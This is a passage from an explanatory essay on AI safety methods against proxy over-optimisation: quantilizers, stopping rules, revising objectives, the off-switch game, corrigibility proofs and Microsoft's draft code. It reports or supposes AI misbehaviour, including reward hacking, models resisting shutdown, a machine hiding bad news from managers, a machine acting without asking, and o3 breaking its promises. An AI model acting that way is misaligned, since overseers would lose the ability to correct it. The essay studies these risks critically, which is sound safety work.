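| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |

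Each further step multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less output than the step before.

This limit holds whatever the size or distribution of the errors in the objective, unlike the earlier results about light and heavy tails. It also applies when developers keep the best-scoring of 100 answers. Any given answer has 100 chances to appear, so it is at most 100 times as likely as usual, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent.

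Two small experiments suggest that the idea can work. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) put agents in a gridworld with one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 and a faulty square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the faulty square. A quantilizing agent earned much more true reward, though its results varied a lot between runs. An agent that picked at random among the squares that looked good, and then stayed there, would average 0.72 with four goals but only 0.45 with one, because it would pick the faulty square half the time.

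Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simple games, using scores that rewarded the wrong thing. In one game, the player was supposed to make a one-legged robot hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. The quantilizers did better than a maximiser in all three games. They clearly beat imitation of the players only in the hopping game, with q at 1 per cent, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

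### When the guarantee is worth little

Limiting the risk to a multiple of the managers' own is reassuring only if their risk is small to begin with. If one in a hundred of their plans led to disaster, a quantilizer with q at 1 per cent might choose a disastrous plan every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted ranges of actions would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but many human plans are harmless mainly because their makers can't carry them out. The same plans might be dangerous if a machine could carry them out.

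The risk also builds up over many decisions. If each decision had a one in ten thousand chance of causing a disaster, a machine that made a new decision every day would be more likely than not to cause one within 19 years.

Decisions can be much more dangerous in combination. Suppose disaster requires three particular choices in a row, and people make each of them 1 per cent of the time. People would make all three only one time in a million. But if each choice is in the top 1 per cent for its decision, a quantilizer will make all three every time.

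The company could avoid this by applying q to a plan for the whole year instead of to each day's decision. But then the machine would achieve much less, because very few randomly chosen years are good on every day. If daily output followed a bell curve and varied independently from day to day, choosing from the top 1 per cent of each day's plans would raise it by an average of 2.7 standard deviations. Choosing from the top 1 per cent of whole years would raise it by only 0.14. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to sequences of decisions, but treats the unknown harm as a penalty on individual steps.

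The guarantee can also mislead when ordinary actions do a lot of both good and harm that the objective doesn't count. Suppose 1 per cent of the managers' plans do 100 units of uncounted harm, and another 1 per cent do 100 units of uncounted good. On average the managers do no net harm. If the harmful plans make the most steel, the quantilizer will keep all of them and discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if the uncounted effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

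An agent that accepts any plan above some standard might meet that standard by building a maximiser. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, a quantilizer can avoid this if building a maximiser would be a bizarre thing to do in its trusted range. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. If its trusted range is what AI engineers normally do, that range will include building systems that maximise a score.

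### Stopping in time

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop maximising the proxy before the harm outweighs the benefit. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small simulated worlds, using proxies that blended each task's true reward with a randomly generated one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

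Their stopping rule represents each way of behaving as a point in a space with many dimensions, based on how often it leads to each action in each situation. The proxy and the true reward are directions in that space, and the angle between them measures how much they differ. If designers know that this angle is at most 30 degrees, any change in behaviour within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, so it can't reduce the true reward. Training continues only while its changes stay within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction.

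This rule prevented the fall every time, but the agents lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, because they often stopped when they could safely have continued. The designers also have to know how wrong the proxy might be, and a company that had never thought about air pressure would have no basis for choosing an angle.

Neth considers a simpler version that he calls "chill optimization". People let the machine maximise a proxy, stop it when they notice things getting worse, and try to construct a better proxy. They need to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but they don't have to measure it. Neth thinks this is a plausible remedy in public policy, although governments may have legal or institutional reasons to continue with a failing measure.

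It would work well for the content recommendation system described earlier, if its designers could tell that users' lives were getting worse. They could stop near the best point and lose almost nothing. It is riskier for bodily needs. People would notice a water shortage within a day, but cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear. Neth also warns that people may not know why things are getting worse. The crew of Biosphere 2 watched their oxygen fall for over a year without knowing that the soil and concrete were responsible.

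### Revising the objective

People can give the machine a new proxy whenever the old one starts to fail, instead of stopping the machine for good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add this to their model by letting people step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the machine off.

Without further assumptions, people should switch the machine off at once, because between two interventions it might destroy a huge amount of some unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy.

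If the machine is efficient, people should build the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, roughly those that do the most good per unit of resources. Small improvements in this proxy are then certain to raise true utility. Other attributes eventually become more urgent, so the machine must change the world slowly enough for people to update the proxy before optimisation goes too far.

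If the machine can also hold every unmentioned attribute constant, people can reach the best possible state. At each stage, they name only the most and least sensitive attributes and let the machine trade one against the other. The table applies this to the recommendation system, where the squares of the four attributes can total at most 100.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True utility |
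|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Proxy is revenue plus well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| Proxy is revenue plus engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.8 |
| Proxy is diversity plus well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy leaves out half of what people care about, but using three of them in turn leads to the best state. In the earlier example, keeping revenue plus engagement as the proxy throughout led to only 14.1.

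Neth objects that this depends on measuring what the proxy was supposed to replace. Every attribute may have to go into the proxy at some point, so people must be able to measure all of them. To find the sensitivities, they must also know how true utility responds to each attribute. He asks why people who could do all this would need a proxy. Holding the unmentioned attributes constant is also hard when nobody can measure them.

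This is a serious problem for the procedure in the table, but less so for revision in general. A thirsty person knows that water matters more than another tonne of steel, without being able to put a number on either. Neth accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes avoid failure. He also mentions using several proxies at once and requiring the machine to do well on all of them, though the proxies could all omit the same thing.

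Companies that train language models already revise their proxies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the damage from optimising too hard for their scores, but each round helps less than the last.

### A machine that expects correction

In all these methods, people decide when to intervene, and the machine has no reason of its own to cooperate. A fixed objective usually gives it a reason to resist, because a machine whose objective is to make as much steel as possible will make less if someone switches it off.

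Russell and others have proposed building machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues studied a simple case called the *off-switch game*. Suppose the steel machine has a plan to divert a river, and it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks a manager who knows what people want, the expected value is 6, because the manager will allow the plan only if it is good. The machine therefore does best by its own standards if it leaves the manager in control.

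The result changes if managers make mistakes. If the manager misjudges a fraction m of plans, asking is worth 6 − 10m, so the machine should still ask as long as m is below 40 per cent. But if the machine is 99.9 per cent sure that its plan is good, it should ask only a manager who is wrong less than one time in a thousand. A confident but mistaken machine would therefore divert the river without asking, even though correction would be most useful in that case.

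A machine that reliably accepted correction would solve the problem of fragile values in principle, because nobody would need a complete description of human values beforehand. The company could leave selenium off its list and add it when someone fell ill. People would also keep deciding what future they wanted, so their values could shape it without anyone writing them down. And "let people correct you" is far shorter than a description of everything people care about, so designers might have a better chance of getting it right.

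Continued human correction depends on people noticing what is wrong while they can still put it right, and on the machine not influencing what they notice. If a machine obeyed every order but showed its managers only good news, they would rarely order it to stop. The people in control also have to want what is good for everyone else. The owners of the steel company could understand what was happening to the water and still tell the machine to carry on.

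It is also unclear whether today's training produces machines like this. Neth cites evidence that some language models resist shutdown, although it is uncertain how much of this is role-play. He still thinks it is arguably easier to make a machine accept shutdown than to construct the right proxy for every situation.

#### Formal results on corrigibility

Researchers call a machine *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Proofs from 2025 and 2026 give conditions under which an idealised machine is certain to be corrigible, even when the machine and its human supervisor each see only part of the situation.

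The machine in these proofs has five separate scores, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. This order prevents any gain in steel from outweighing the loss of the off switch, as a large enough gain could if the scores were combined into one. If the machine learns or plans imperfectly, its chance of failure grows in proportion to its errors, not exponentially.

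Related proofs support choosing a short list. If people and machines have to agree on many separate values, the information they must exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of values, even if they all reason perfectly.

None of the five scores is explicitly about keeping people alive. The fourth is supposed to cover it, since killing everyone would permanently remove a great many options. Human survival therefore depends on how well someone has defined irreversible effects, which is difficult in the same ways as defining the side-effect penalties discussed earlier.

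Strict priorities also create a problem when almost any action might very slightly change the chance that a machine's off switch will work next year. A machine that cared about that chance above all else would never get round to its task. The proofs avoid this by applying the safety scores only to the machine's next step, so the scores could miss harm that builds up slowly over many steps. It is also unclear how well anyone could train a language model to keep to such an order of priorities.

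#### Microsoft's draft code

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. The code ranks human control above finishing a task. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, described it in a Reuters interview as a constitution of sorts (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal reported that month that the code requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

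A steelmaking machine that followed this code would miss its production target rather than override a manager who told it to leave the river alone. But the code only describes how models should behave. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page draft as a guide for developing models in 2027 and beyond, so there is no evidence yet of how well Microsoft's training will make them follow it. The late version of o3 broke its promises even though it had correctly identified what OpenAI's leaders wanted.

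### What cautious machines give up

All these remedies reduce what a machine can achieve. MIRI says quantilizing reduces the benefits of very capable AI as well as its risks. A machine that waits for approval works no faster than the people who approve its plans, and one that stops early misses some of the possible gains.

A company may also feel pressure to give up the protection gradually. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer's fraction, q, to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk rises until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. A company that had lowered q from 10 per cent to 1 per cent without trouble might easily take this as evidence that 0.1 per cent was safe. If its competitors already used 0.1 per cent, it might lose customers by waiting to find out.

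But much useful work doesn't require extreme optimisation. People already make steel, treat illnesses and write software with plans that are far from the best possible. In the bell-curve example, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent of plans gets two-thirds of the improvement of one that keeps the top 0.01 per cent, with a hundredth of the possible risk. A machine could also achieve a lot by doing ordinary human work much faster than people do, without any plan that a person would find strange.

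This reply is weaker where most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional ideas, as in some scientific research. If a cure for a disease is something people would never try, a quantilizer that imitates them will never find it. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether a quantilizer could do the most important tasks.

Making some machines cautious also does not protect people from the others. If a hundred companies ran their steelworks with quantilizers that left the rivers alone, one company with a maximiser could still take the water the others had left, unless the cautious machines or the governments that relied on them were able to stop it.
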